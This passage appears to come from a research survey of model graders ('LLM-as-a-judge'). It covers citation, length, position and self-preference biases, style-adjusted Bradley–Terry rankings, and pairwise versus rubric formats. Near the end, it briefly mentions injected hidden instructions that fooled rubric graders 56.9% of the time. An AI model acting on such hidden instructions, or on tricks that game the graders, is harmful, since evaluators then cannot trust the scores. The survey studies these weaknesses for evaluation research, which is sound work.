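GPT-5.5 usually marked an answer down for extra evidence text, but preferred the answer when that text had source labels. Padded answers lost at least 92% of the time with every grader, so the added length does not explain why the citation block won.

Whether all of this preference is bias depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The basic instruction was to judge which answer was "better overall", and a reader who wants to check a claim could reasonably prefer the one with source titles. Human annotators found no difference in 183 of 200 natural pairs, but they were asked mainly about correctness, not which answer they would rather receive. The preference is clearly an error if the evaluator only wants to know which answer is right, but some of it may be justified in a research report, where a client needs to trace each figure.

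### Stricter instructions and lost distinctions

The obvious remedy is to tell the grader to ignore citations. Zhao and colleagues tried five levels of instruction:

- Level 0 asks for the better answer overall.
- Level 1 adds a warning not to prefer an answer merely because it looks cited.
- Level 2 tells the grader to ignore citation format, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information.
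- Level 3 puts correctness first, and allows more complete support or more specific reasoning to break a tie.
- Level 4 requires a tie whenever both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if one supports it better.

Strict instructions removed the bias almost completely. On the equivalent pairs, all three graders called a tie every time. But evaluators also need graders to notice real differences, so the researchers built 100 HotpotQA pairs in which both answers were correct but the cited one left out a necessary step. For example, one question was where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, and mention a people called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer explains their connection to the Black Seminoles. Two annotators, who didn't know which answer the researchers expected to win, both preferred the plain one in 91 pairs and called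 the other nine ties.

The next table shows how often each grader chose the better, plain answer. Nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties.

| Instructions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Level 1 | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Level 2 | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 97% |
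| Level 3 | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 90% | 43% |
| Level 4 | 2% | 11% | 15% | 25.5% | 52% |
| Two-step method | 99% | 100% | 97% | 98.5% | 96.5% |

The large fall at level 4 mostly shows that the graders followed the prompt's instruction to ignore this kind of gap. Level 3 is more informative because the graders could use the missing step as a tiebreaker. Even so, Claude called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 21%. Claude called at least one tie on 42 of the 100 pairs, and the annotators had called a tie on only five of those 42.

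Such ties shrink the measured gap between systems. If one system always includes the necessary step and the other always omits it, the better system's half-credit win rate with Claude as the grader falls from 100% at level 0 to about 86% at level 3 and 56% at level 4. Dropping the ties would keep the rate at 100%, but it would be based on fewer pairs as the level rises.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the grader and the task. In 50 FinQA pairs where one answer left out a step of the arithmetic, Claude still chose the better answer 94% of the time at level 3, but DeepSeek's rate fell to 46%. A benchmark that tests only for clear mistakes would miss this, because the three commercial graders still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was simply wrong.

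The first two rows of the table suggest that a mild warning may be enough, without the strict prompts. Even with no warning, the graders almost never let citations outweigh a missing step, but citations did affect their choices when the answers were close. On 100 pairs where the plain answer was only slightly more specific, GPT-5.5 chose the cited one 50.5% of the time at level 0, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10%. The mild warning at level 1 reduced all three figures to zero and lowered results on the pairs with a missing step by at most three points. However, Zhao and colleagues report results on the equivalent pairs only for plain and strict instructions, so it is unclear whether a mild warning would also be enough there.

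They propose a two-step method instead. In the first call, the grader rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields: the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source titles and other citation formatting. In the second call, the grader compares the two records without seeing the original answers. This restored the share of correct verdicts to at least 96.5% for all five graders, and the answer with citations never won.

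The two-step method used about four times as many tokens as a single call and cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. Much of the judging may happen in the first step. An entry under "missing support" makes the verdict almost obvious, so the experiment doesn't show how much the masked comparison contributes. Rewriting a slide deck as text would also remove the layout the client is paying for.

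Formatting can also change a whole ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared four simple systems on 200 questions. Two of the systems gave the same full explanation, one with citations and one without. With GPT-5.5 as the grader and plain instructions, the cited version had a half-credit win rate of 98.2% across all its opponents, and the uncited version had 66.6%. In direct comparisons between the two, the cited version won 371 of 400 and tied 29. With the two-step method, all 400 were ties. With DeepSeek as the grader, the two versions were nearly level even under plain instructions.

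### Three meanings of a tie

A high tie rate can therefore reflect good or bad grading, and Zhao and colleagues separate three cases. A tie is correct if two answers differ only in irrelevant presentation. It can fairly express uncertainty if people can't see a clear difference either. On the 100 pairs with slightly different specificity, at least one annotator called a tie on 96, and the commercial graders called ties in 93% to 99.5% of comparisons at levels 2 and 3. But when people agree that one answer is better, a tie means the grader has lost information.

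The total number of ties can't distinguish these cases, and neither can the tie models described earlier, which use only the verdicts. Evaluators can tell them apart by including pairs that people have already judged, some equivalent and some with a modest but clear gap in quality. If a new prompt produces more ties on both kinds, it has made the grader less sensitive as well as less biased.

### Length

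Answer length was an early concern with model graders. AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo as both the grader and the baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with its standard answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%. A developer could therefore raise a model's win rate substantially by adding one sentence to the prompt.

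After a statistical adjustment for length, the same two figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 systems, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most 0.010 for each of the 21 graders. At that value, a one-standard-deviation increase in the length difference would go with a change of only about half a percentage point in an answer's chance of winning.

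Better graders may explain part of the contrast, but probably not all of it. Two of the 21 graders, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o, came out within weeks of the AlpacaEval study, yet their correlations were only 0.008 and 0.003. The experiments also measured different things. Dubois and colleagues changed the instructions to a model and measured the effect on its win rate. Asking for more detail can add useful explanation as well as extra words, so some of the 41-point swing may reflect a real preference for fuller answers. Norman and colleagues used existing answers by different models, whose length and quality varied together in unknown ways. If the longer answers were slightly better on average, a fair grader would show a positive correlation, and a correlation near zero could hide a preference for brevity.

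TraceJudgeBench tested padding more directly, using pairs of answers that differed only in empty text, and current graders strongly preferred the shorter answer. Together, the results suggest that good graders no longer favor padding in short answers. They don't show whether graders would prefer a 40-page report to an equally good 15-page one. Norman and colleagues, who used only one set of instructions, also warn against assuming that the problem is gone in other settings.

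### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Evaluators who can't create matched pairs can try to adjust for style afterwards. The Bradley–Terry model gives A odds of a/b against B. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, to which evaluators can add a term for style:

log odds that A wins = log a − log b + g × z

Here z measures how much A's work differs from B's in some feature, and g is the effect of that feature on the verdict. When z is zero, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

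In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used this method on human votes. For length, they defined z as

(length of A's answer − length of B's) / (length of A's answer + length of B's).

Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes the measure proportional. A difference of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

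Suppose A's report is sometimes one and a half times as long as B's, so z is 0.2, and A wins 70% of those comparisons. On other tasks B's report is one and a half times as long as A's, so z is −0.2, and A wins 50%. Then

log a − log b + 0.2g = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.847

log a − log b − 0.2g = log(0.50/0.50) = 0.

Adding the equations gives log a − log b = 0.424, and subtracting them gives g = 2.12. With reports of equal length, A would win about 60% of the time. If A writes the longer report on nine tasks out of ten, its raw win rate is 68%, a lead of 131 Elo points. Adjusting for length reduces the lead to 74 points.

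Li and colleagues estimated the strengths of all the systems jointly with the effects of response length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading systems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. People cast these votes, so replacing a model grader with humans would not have removed the effect of style.

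Dubois and colleagues used a similar regression for AlpacaEval but gave each system its own length effect. They also added a term for each task's difficulty and used a length curve that flattens out, so that the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. To get the adjusted win rate, they set the length difference to zero and averaged the predicted chances of winning across all tasks.

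A developer can exploit this type of correction by cutting all of a system's weak answers down to a few characters and leaving its best ones at full length. The regression then attributes the short answers' losses to their length and predicts that the system would do well if it wrote more. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers by GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Penalising large length effects in the fit lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that asking one trained model for answers of different lengths could also move its adjusted win rate anywhere from 23% to 29%.

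The same kind of term can correct for influences other than style. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives an example from May. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and systems from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each effect to its Bradley–Terry fit.

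### When style is part of the work

A style term looks like the order term from the previous section, but evaluators can't interpret it as confidently. They can assign order at random, but the length of a report depends on the system that wrote it. A may write longer reports on the tasks it researches best. In the example above, A's 70% on the tasks where its report was longer could then come from better research, and adjusting for length would wrongly lower A's score.

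Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials of length and formatting as a next step. In Arena's *sentiment control*, which extends the method to emotional tone, the researchers also warn that a positive tone may correlate with better answers. TraceJudgeBench avoids the problem because its researchers make the changes themselves, but only for the features they thought to vary.

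Even if evaluators knew a feature's exact effect, they would still have to decide whether to adjust for it. Clear icons and well-spaced labels make a stage plot better, because staff have to read it quickly in a dark venue, so removing the effect of layout would leave out much of the task. Bold type in a legal memo, however, may add nothing. A win rate adjusted for length estimates how systems would compare if their reports were equally long, but clients get the reports at their actual lengths.

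*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* points out that many requests don't make clear how long the answer should be, and recommends stating a limit. If a client asks for two pages, the grader can mark down a nine-page report for breaking that instruction. For requests without a limit, evaluators should publish the win rate with and without the adjustment for length or formatting. A large difference means the ranking depends on how much readers value those features.

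### Having graders judge each other's families

Researchers study the influence of authorship by giving the same work to graders from different companies. Dubois and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2024. The table shows four models' length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, according to three graders.

| Grader | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
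| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5% against the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo's answers. That was almost 13 points more than GPT-4 Turbo gave them. Mistral Large also rated the other three models higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, by about seven points on average, so only about six points of the gap are specific to its own answers and may reflect self-preference. The general difference may have arisen because GPT-4 Turbo favoured its own answers, or because Mistral Large was a less accurate grader whose errors pulled every result toward 50%. All three graders ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral Large rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own.

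Two graders aren't enough to show which one is biased. If X's grader gives X's system 65% against Y's, and Y's grader gives it 50%, the 15-point gap could come from bias in either grader or both, or from a legitimate difference in how they judge quality. Researchers need an independent standard, such as expert verdicts or tasks with known answers.

### Separating deserved preference from self-preference

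Early studies often counted how frequently a grader chose its own answer. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that models favoured their own news summaries, and that models better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger preference. That same year, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that graders gave higher marks than people did to text whose wording was predictable to the grader, whether or not the grader had written it. A grader could therefore favour its own work without recognising it.

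A model that writes better answers should choose its own more often, so later researchers tried to subtract this deserved preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a grader's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for their true quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers from November, compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from other models. If the other models rank an answer third on average and its own model ranks it second, the measured bias is one place, regardless of the answer's quality.

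These measures still count some ordinary mistakes as self-preference. Suppose a grader's own answer is better on 70% of tasks, and it correctly chooses that answer 95% of the time. On the other 30% its answer is worse, but it still chooses it 40% of the time. It then chooses its own answer on 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5% of tasks, which is 8.5 points more than the share on which its answer is better. But a model that got a problem wrong may not understand it well enough to recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. To separate this from self-preference, researchers can replace the grader's wrong answer with an equally wrong one by another model. If the grader chooses the replacement 35% of the time, only 5 of the 40 points on those tasks depend on who wrote the answer.

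*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to repeat four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs in all. It defines self-preference as how much more likely a grader is to choose its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one by another model. On average, 89.6% of the apparent bias also appeared when the grader's own answer was absent, which leaves 10.4% as possible self-preference. In half of the experiments, the remaining effect was not statistically significant.

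The effect persisted in some cases. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20 points more than other models' wrong answers, though it made only 20 errors. Llama 3.2 3B went from 30.6% to five points below the comparison. In a repeat of the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were also less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models'. Asking graders to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the bias, and seemed to worsen it in the Qwen models.

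This is the best evidence that older studies overstated self-preference, but it has limits. The graders were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, and on open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was inferior. The comparison with substitute answers also measures only a grader's preference for its own work. If some substitutes came from another model in the grader's family, subtracting their results would also remove any preference for the family. That preference is what matters when a company's newest model grades its next one.

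### GPT-5.5 and Claude as rival graders

In July 2026, *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues) tested family preference on agents' work. Its 16 programming scenarios are based on developers' daily work. A language model plays the user twice in each scenario, once neutral and once mildly rude, which makes 32 sessions per agent. The grader reads the whole record of a session, including messages, tool calls and file edits, and compares agents on five criteria: end result, instruction-following, avoidable mistakes, tool use and how pleasant the agent was to work with.

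The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare the same sessions by agents built on those two models. The graders picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each grader favoured the agent from its own family, and in 5% each favoured the other's. Both graders still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average.

| Criterion | Each grader favoured its own family | Each grader favoured the other family |
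|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 11 | 0 |
| End result | 7 | 3 |
| Tool use | 7 | 2 |
| Instruction-following | 3 | 2 |
| Avoidable mistakes | 1 | 0 |

If authorship made no difference, the 36 disagreements should split about evenly. If they were independent, a 29–7 split would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The disagreements aren't independent, because up to five come from the same session, but the verdicts on pleasantness, only one per session, split 11–0. Family preference, or at least a shared family taste, is therefore a likely explanation. A grader may honestly prefer the conversational style that its developer trained into both models. Podivilov and colleagues had no expert verdicts on these pairs, so they couldn't tell which grader was closer to what users would want.

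Changing the grader shifted the scores by about 4% of the full range on average, too little to change the overall winner, but it could matter more between closer rivals. The researchers use GPT-5.4 as the only grader for their leaderboard, which keeps the standard constant but not necessarily neutral. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard by 73.0 to 70.2 when both run in the researchers' own software. On the automatic checks, which don't depend on a model's opinion, Claude passed 26 of 32 sessions and GPT-5.5 passed 24. The grader's preference for models from its own family could explain GPT-5.5's leaderboard lead, but so could chance.

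Podivilov and colleagues also swapped the order of the agents. A positive score means the agent shown second did better. The average score for the end result was −0.39 when Claude Opus 4.7 came first and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 second, and 0.35 when the order was reversed. Separating quality from order as in the previous section gives Opus a lead of 0.37 and an order effect of −0.02. The order effect was at most 0.04 on any criterion, both for this pair and for two sets of sessions by the same model, GLM-5.1.

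That is reassuring about average position bias, but the grader also received a separate review of each agent's session before comparing the two sessions, which may have made it less sensitive to order. The GLM-5.1 comparison shows another source of uncertainty. The same model produced both sets of sessions, yet they differed by 0.20 on the end result, more than half the gap between Opus and Haiku.

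### Preference leakage

A grader may also favour another company's system if that system was trained on the grader's output. Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers written by an existing one. The student reproduces some of the patterns in those answers, and the existing model may score those patterns highly if evaluators later use it as the grader. *Preference Leakage* (2025) named this problem and found that each grader was clearly biased toward its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and it was hardest to detect on subjective questions.

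Choosing a grader from an unrelated company therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality. A model may have been trained on the output of another company's model, and developers seldom publish a full list of the models that wrote their training data. Comparing company names wouldn't reveal the bias, because the grader would seem to be judging a competitor. As with other errors that differ between systems, evaluators can check for this bias using expert verdicts on each system's work, even if they never learn its cause.

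## Experiments comparing pairwise verdicts with scores and rubrics

In all the experiments described so far, graders chose between two pieces of work. Researchers can also vary only the format, by having the same graders judge the same work both in pairs and one piece at a time. When judging one piece at a time, the grader gives it a pointwise score, such as 85 out of 100, or checks it against a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. The researchers then count the piece with the higher mark as the winner, and equal marks as a tie.

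### Seven thousand pairs in both formats

In March 2026, Landesberg compared pairwise verdicts with separate scores on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers (*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*). The study concerned best-of-n selection, in which a system writes several answers to a question and a grader picks the one to send. GPT-5 scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 100, and also compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed. Landesberg judged both methods against the reference score that came with each answer in the data set.

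| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

The formats are only six points apart when ties are left out. Most of the pairwise advantage comes from pairs whose scores tied, where a system choosing an answer could only pick at random. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied although the reference preferred one answer. GPT-5 could evidently detect many of these differences when given both answers together, since it named a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% where the reference scores were close and 94.1% where they were far apart.

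The advantage disappeared in a small follow-up, in which the grader had to find the best of four answers by comparing all six pairs. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each format achieved. With GPT-4.1 mini on 100 questions, separate scores achieved 26.2% and comparisons 12.3%. With GPT-5 on 40 questions, separate scores achieved 79.8% and comparisons 68.6%, and the comparisons used twice as many tokens. Forty questions are too few for a firm conclusion, especially as GPT-5's scores had achieved only 21.0% on the main set of 5,000. Still, the follow-up suggests that a format that works for two answers may not work for four.

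### How coarse scores create ties

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 values, but GPT-5 used only about 20 of them. If a grader used k scores equally often, two unrelated answers would tie with probability 1/k. When it uses some scores more than others, the probability is the sum of the squared shares. Suppose a grader gives 85 to half of all answers, 90 to 30% and 80 to 20%. Two answers then tie with probability

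0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38,

and the three scores are worth only 1/0.38 = 2.6 equally used ones.

Gondara and colleagues applied this measure to three graders and 15,406 answers to 4,000 requests, in the October 2026 study that also separated slot bias from quality. The graders used no more than 37 of the 101 values, and most of their scores were multiples of five. The 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, depending on how much weight rare scores get. The table uses the measure from the example. Its last column shows how often the grader's top choice was also the best answer according to GPT-4's scores. A random choice would match that best answer 36% of the time.

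| Format | Equally used levels | Requests with a tie for first place | Top choice matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| All pairs compared | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The number of ties depended almost entirely on the format, not the grader. Comparing all pairs nearly eliminated ties but produced worse choices than the 0–100 scale. One reason is position bias, since the answer listed first also appeared first in each of its pairs. With four answers, the grader Nemotron chose the first-listed one 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Because position bias can also break ties, a low tie rate doesn't prove that a grader is sensitive to differences in quality.

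Two answers tie more often when they respond to the same question, because scores depend heavily on the question. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between questions and 26% was between answers to the same question. About two thirds of same-question pairs tied, so the grader was effectively using only about one and a half score levels.

These ties may matter less when researchers use the selected answers as training data. Gondara and colleagues trained small models on answers selected using each format. These models were generally better than models trained on randomly chosen answers, but the formats did not rank in a consistent order. The study was too small to rule out differences of several points in win rate between formats.

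### Reading the whole distribution of scores

A model grader can give two pieces of work the same score even when its probabilities favor one of them. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and evaluators normally keep only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) instead averages all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. In the paper's illustration, the most likely score for each of two stories is 5 out of 5, but the averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so the story with the higher average wins.

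The average score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 tests with four graders. On RewardBench, using the average raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's separate scores from 84.0% to 88.0%, while the best version of direct comparison reached 90.5%. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the right winner in 72% of those. Offering 99 possible scores instead of nine didn't reduce ties, which then occurred on 20% of pairs.

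Asking the graders to explain their reasoning before scoring often made the averages less accurate. Once a model has written its reasons, it puts nearly all the probability on one score, so the average loses information about close alternatives. Averaging over probabilities also requires access to them, which some providers don't offer. Landesberg instead averaged five separate scores for each answer, which doesn't require that access. This reduced the share of questions with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

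The three smaller graders that Wang and colleagues tested did better with averaged scores than with direct choices between two answers. A model must consider two pieces of work at once to compare them, so part of the advantage of pairwise comparison depends on having a capable grader.

### Agreement between graders about systems

Comparison may also make an evaluation less dependent on the choice of grader. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, split the variation in judgments into parts. Let S be the variance due to real differences between systems, and J the variance due to graders' particular liking for particular systems. With one grader, the highest possible reliability is

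S / (S + J).

More tasks can't raise this ceiling, because the grader has the same preferences on every task. For scores from 0 to 5, the ceiling was between 0.60 and 0.79 on four sets of tasks with a panel of nine graders, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with only the panel's six current models. For pairwise verdicts in both orders, S was 0.0801 and J was 0.0011, which gives a ceiling of 0.986.

The pairwise test was small, with 11 systems, 19 tasks and four graders in the final analysis. The lower end of its 95% interval (0.93 to 1.00) is only just above the best result for scores from current graders. Better instructions also closed much of the gap. When Anand replaced the general scoring prompt with MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80.

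### Lawyers with rubrics and lawyers with pairs

Most of these experiments used short chatbot answers, but *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) compared the formats on legal work such as client emails, closing checklists and contract clauses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote deliverables for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions for each level asked for a different degree of depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

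Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the results. On one task, a lawyer marked the three deliverables against an expert-written rubric. On the next, the lawyer compared every possible pair of three other deliverables. The same lawyers used both formats, but never on the same task.

The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubric marks did. For each task, the researchers pooled the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, averaged the rubric marks, and correlated each resulting order with the intended one. The mean rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric mark.

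Individual judgments differed much less. The better deliverable won 66.9% of comparisons and got the higher rubric mark 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Pooling the judgments widens this gap. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each verdict is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time, compared with 64% if each verdict is right 54.2% of the time.

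Eight model graders showed the same pattern, including these five:

| Grader | Better work won, comparisons | Better work won, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

However, the researchers constructed the quality levels, and the better deliverable was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. Choosing the longer deliverable would have matched the intended order more often than any grader in the table did. The researchers had lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after the model rewrote the weaker deliverable to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent deliverable's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

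If length helps the longer document equally in both cases, averaging the two figures cancels its effect, just as averaging over an order swap cancels slot bias. The average is 57.0%, so about two thirds of the original advantage over a coin toss was associated with length, though some of that may be because the longer documents were better. The rubrics' figure was 54.2%, only slightly lower, but the study did not repeat the length reversal with rubrics. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between the formats would remain after correcting both for length.

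The rubrics may also have measured something other than the intended quality levels. In about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, both deliverables received the same points. GPT-5.4 gave more positive points to the higher levels (averaging 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 from lowest to highest) but also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), leaving net marks of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The deductions were for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. If the longer deliverables had more of these faults, the deductions were correct and the intended order was partly wrong.

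*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a similar advantage for pairwise comparison when five experts judged paintings. Their comparisons were more consistent than their scores in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The gap was largest for overall merit and artistic mood, and smallest for colour. This suggests comparing helps most where experts find the criteria hard to put into words.

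### How comparison can magnify a bias

Scoring answers separately hides small differences between them, whether or not those differences are relevant. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers, noted which one each grader preferred, and had a language model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. The graders switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored the answers separately.

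In another test, graders had to assess only whether answers followed the formatting instructions. Both answers in each pair followed all of them and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie. Graders tied 85–93% of these pairs when they scored the answers separately, but only 2–7% when they compared them directly.

A format that gave every answer the same score would also do well on both tests, so the researchers checked whether each format could detect errors by adding pairs in which one answer broke one, two or three of the instructions. When the tone was left unchanged, graders usually picked the better answer in both formats. When the faulty answer sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores barely changed.

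The four graders in that study, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, are now old, and stronger graders may be less vulnerable. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested graders on pairs in which the worse answer looks good but departs from the instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the better answer in 52% of pairs when it scored the answers separately and 36% when it compared them. For GPT-4o, the figures were 88% and 86%. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, however, GPT-4o did better with comparisons (69%) than with separate scores (52%).

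Newer graders still decide close comparisons on appearance, as GPT-5.5 did when it favoured answers with citations in TraceJudgeBench. Pairwise comparison can also produce a winner when a grader scores the answers almost equally. In Yagubyan's repeat-run study, the average scores that the two graders gave competing answers differed by no more than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The graders still picked winners when comparing the answers in pairs, and often changed their picks on questions where the scores were nearly equal.

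### What comparisons leave out

A rubric can establish whether work is acceptable, unlike a win in a pairwise comparison. If two agents double-count a company's debt in a financial model, one can still win the comparison, but both would fail a rubric with the criterion "counts debt once".

Experts comparing whole deliverables also overlook things. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), investment bankers compared AI-generated deliverables without knowing which model had produced them. When the researchers later asked the bankers about criteria they might have forgotten, many acknowledged missing critical checks, such as whether the key values in a spreadsheet came from formulas or were typed in. A typed-in value looks the same but won't update when the client changes an assumption. With a rubric that includes this check, the grader has to make it every time.

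Rubrics also record the reasons for a mark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, argues that a bare preference conflicts with an examiner's duty to give reasons. Developers need reasons too, because they can't work out how to fix a spreadsheet if they know only that it lost to another system's.

But whoever writes a rubric must foresee what will matter, and a persuasive brief may succeed in ways that no criterion mentions. Rubric-based graders can also be manipulated: *SoK* cites a study in which attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded against them 56.9% of the time.

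### Combining criteria with pairs

Graders can use a rubric by comparing two pieces of work on each criterion instead of scoring each piece separately. *CriterAlign* (2026) reports how accurately a grader predicted which of two pieces of code programmers preferred. Accuracy was 47.5–50.3% when the grader scored each piece against the criteria and the evaluators combined the results, and 61.8% when it compared the two pieces on each criterion. A single overall comparison without criteria reached 60.4%, so most of the gain came from comparing. The criteria added little until the researchers also filtered out inconsistent ones.

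A grader can also review each piece alone before comparing the two. Jeong and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 68% to 78% but barely improved GPT-4o's.

The grader should still see the original work when it decides. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judge 1,500 pairs. When they reviewed each answer separately and then compared only the reviews, their agreement with human preferences fell by 8.0 and 6.5 points. Asking for criteria and evidence within an ordinary comparison made almost no difference. The two-step method from TraceJudgeBench, which also hides the original work from the final call, worked well on pairs that differed in one known fact. Singh's results suggest the method would lose information on ordinary work, where any detail might matter.

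### Choosing a format

Pairwise comparisons work well for ranking systems whose work is close in quality, particularly when quality is hard to define in advance. Evaluators should use a capable grader, show it each pair in both orders and allow ties. Rubrics work well for deciding whether work is fit to deliver, and they show developers what to fix. They are also safer when developers will tune a system against the grader, because changing a report's tone is much easier than correcting its formulas. An evaluator who needs both a ranking and a check on the facts can use both methods, as Artificial Analysis does in its AA-Briefcase benchmark.

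Separate scores are best for sorting large amounts of work with few judgments. Scoring 1,000 reports once each takes 1,000 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 499,500. Evaluators can average several scores for each report to reduce ties, then compare only the reports near the top in pairs.

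## Tests of whole rankings: known answers and cycles

A ranking of agent systems combines thousands of verdicts, many of which may be wrong. To test whether the ranking can still be right, researchers use tasks with known answers. They rank the systems by the verdicts of a grader that hasn't seen the answer key, then compare the result with a ranking by accuracy. Researchers can also look for cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because no single order fits all the verdicts in a cycle.

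### Which errors average out

Suppose A's work is better than B's on every task, but a grader picks the better piece only 60% of the time. A single verdict is little better than a coin toss. But if the errors on different tasks are independent, A should win about 120 of 200 comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 7, and so come out ahead more than 99% of the time.

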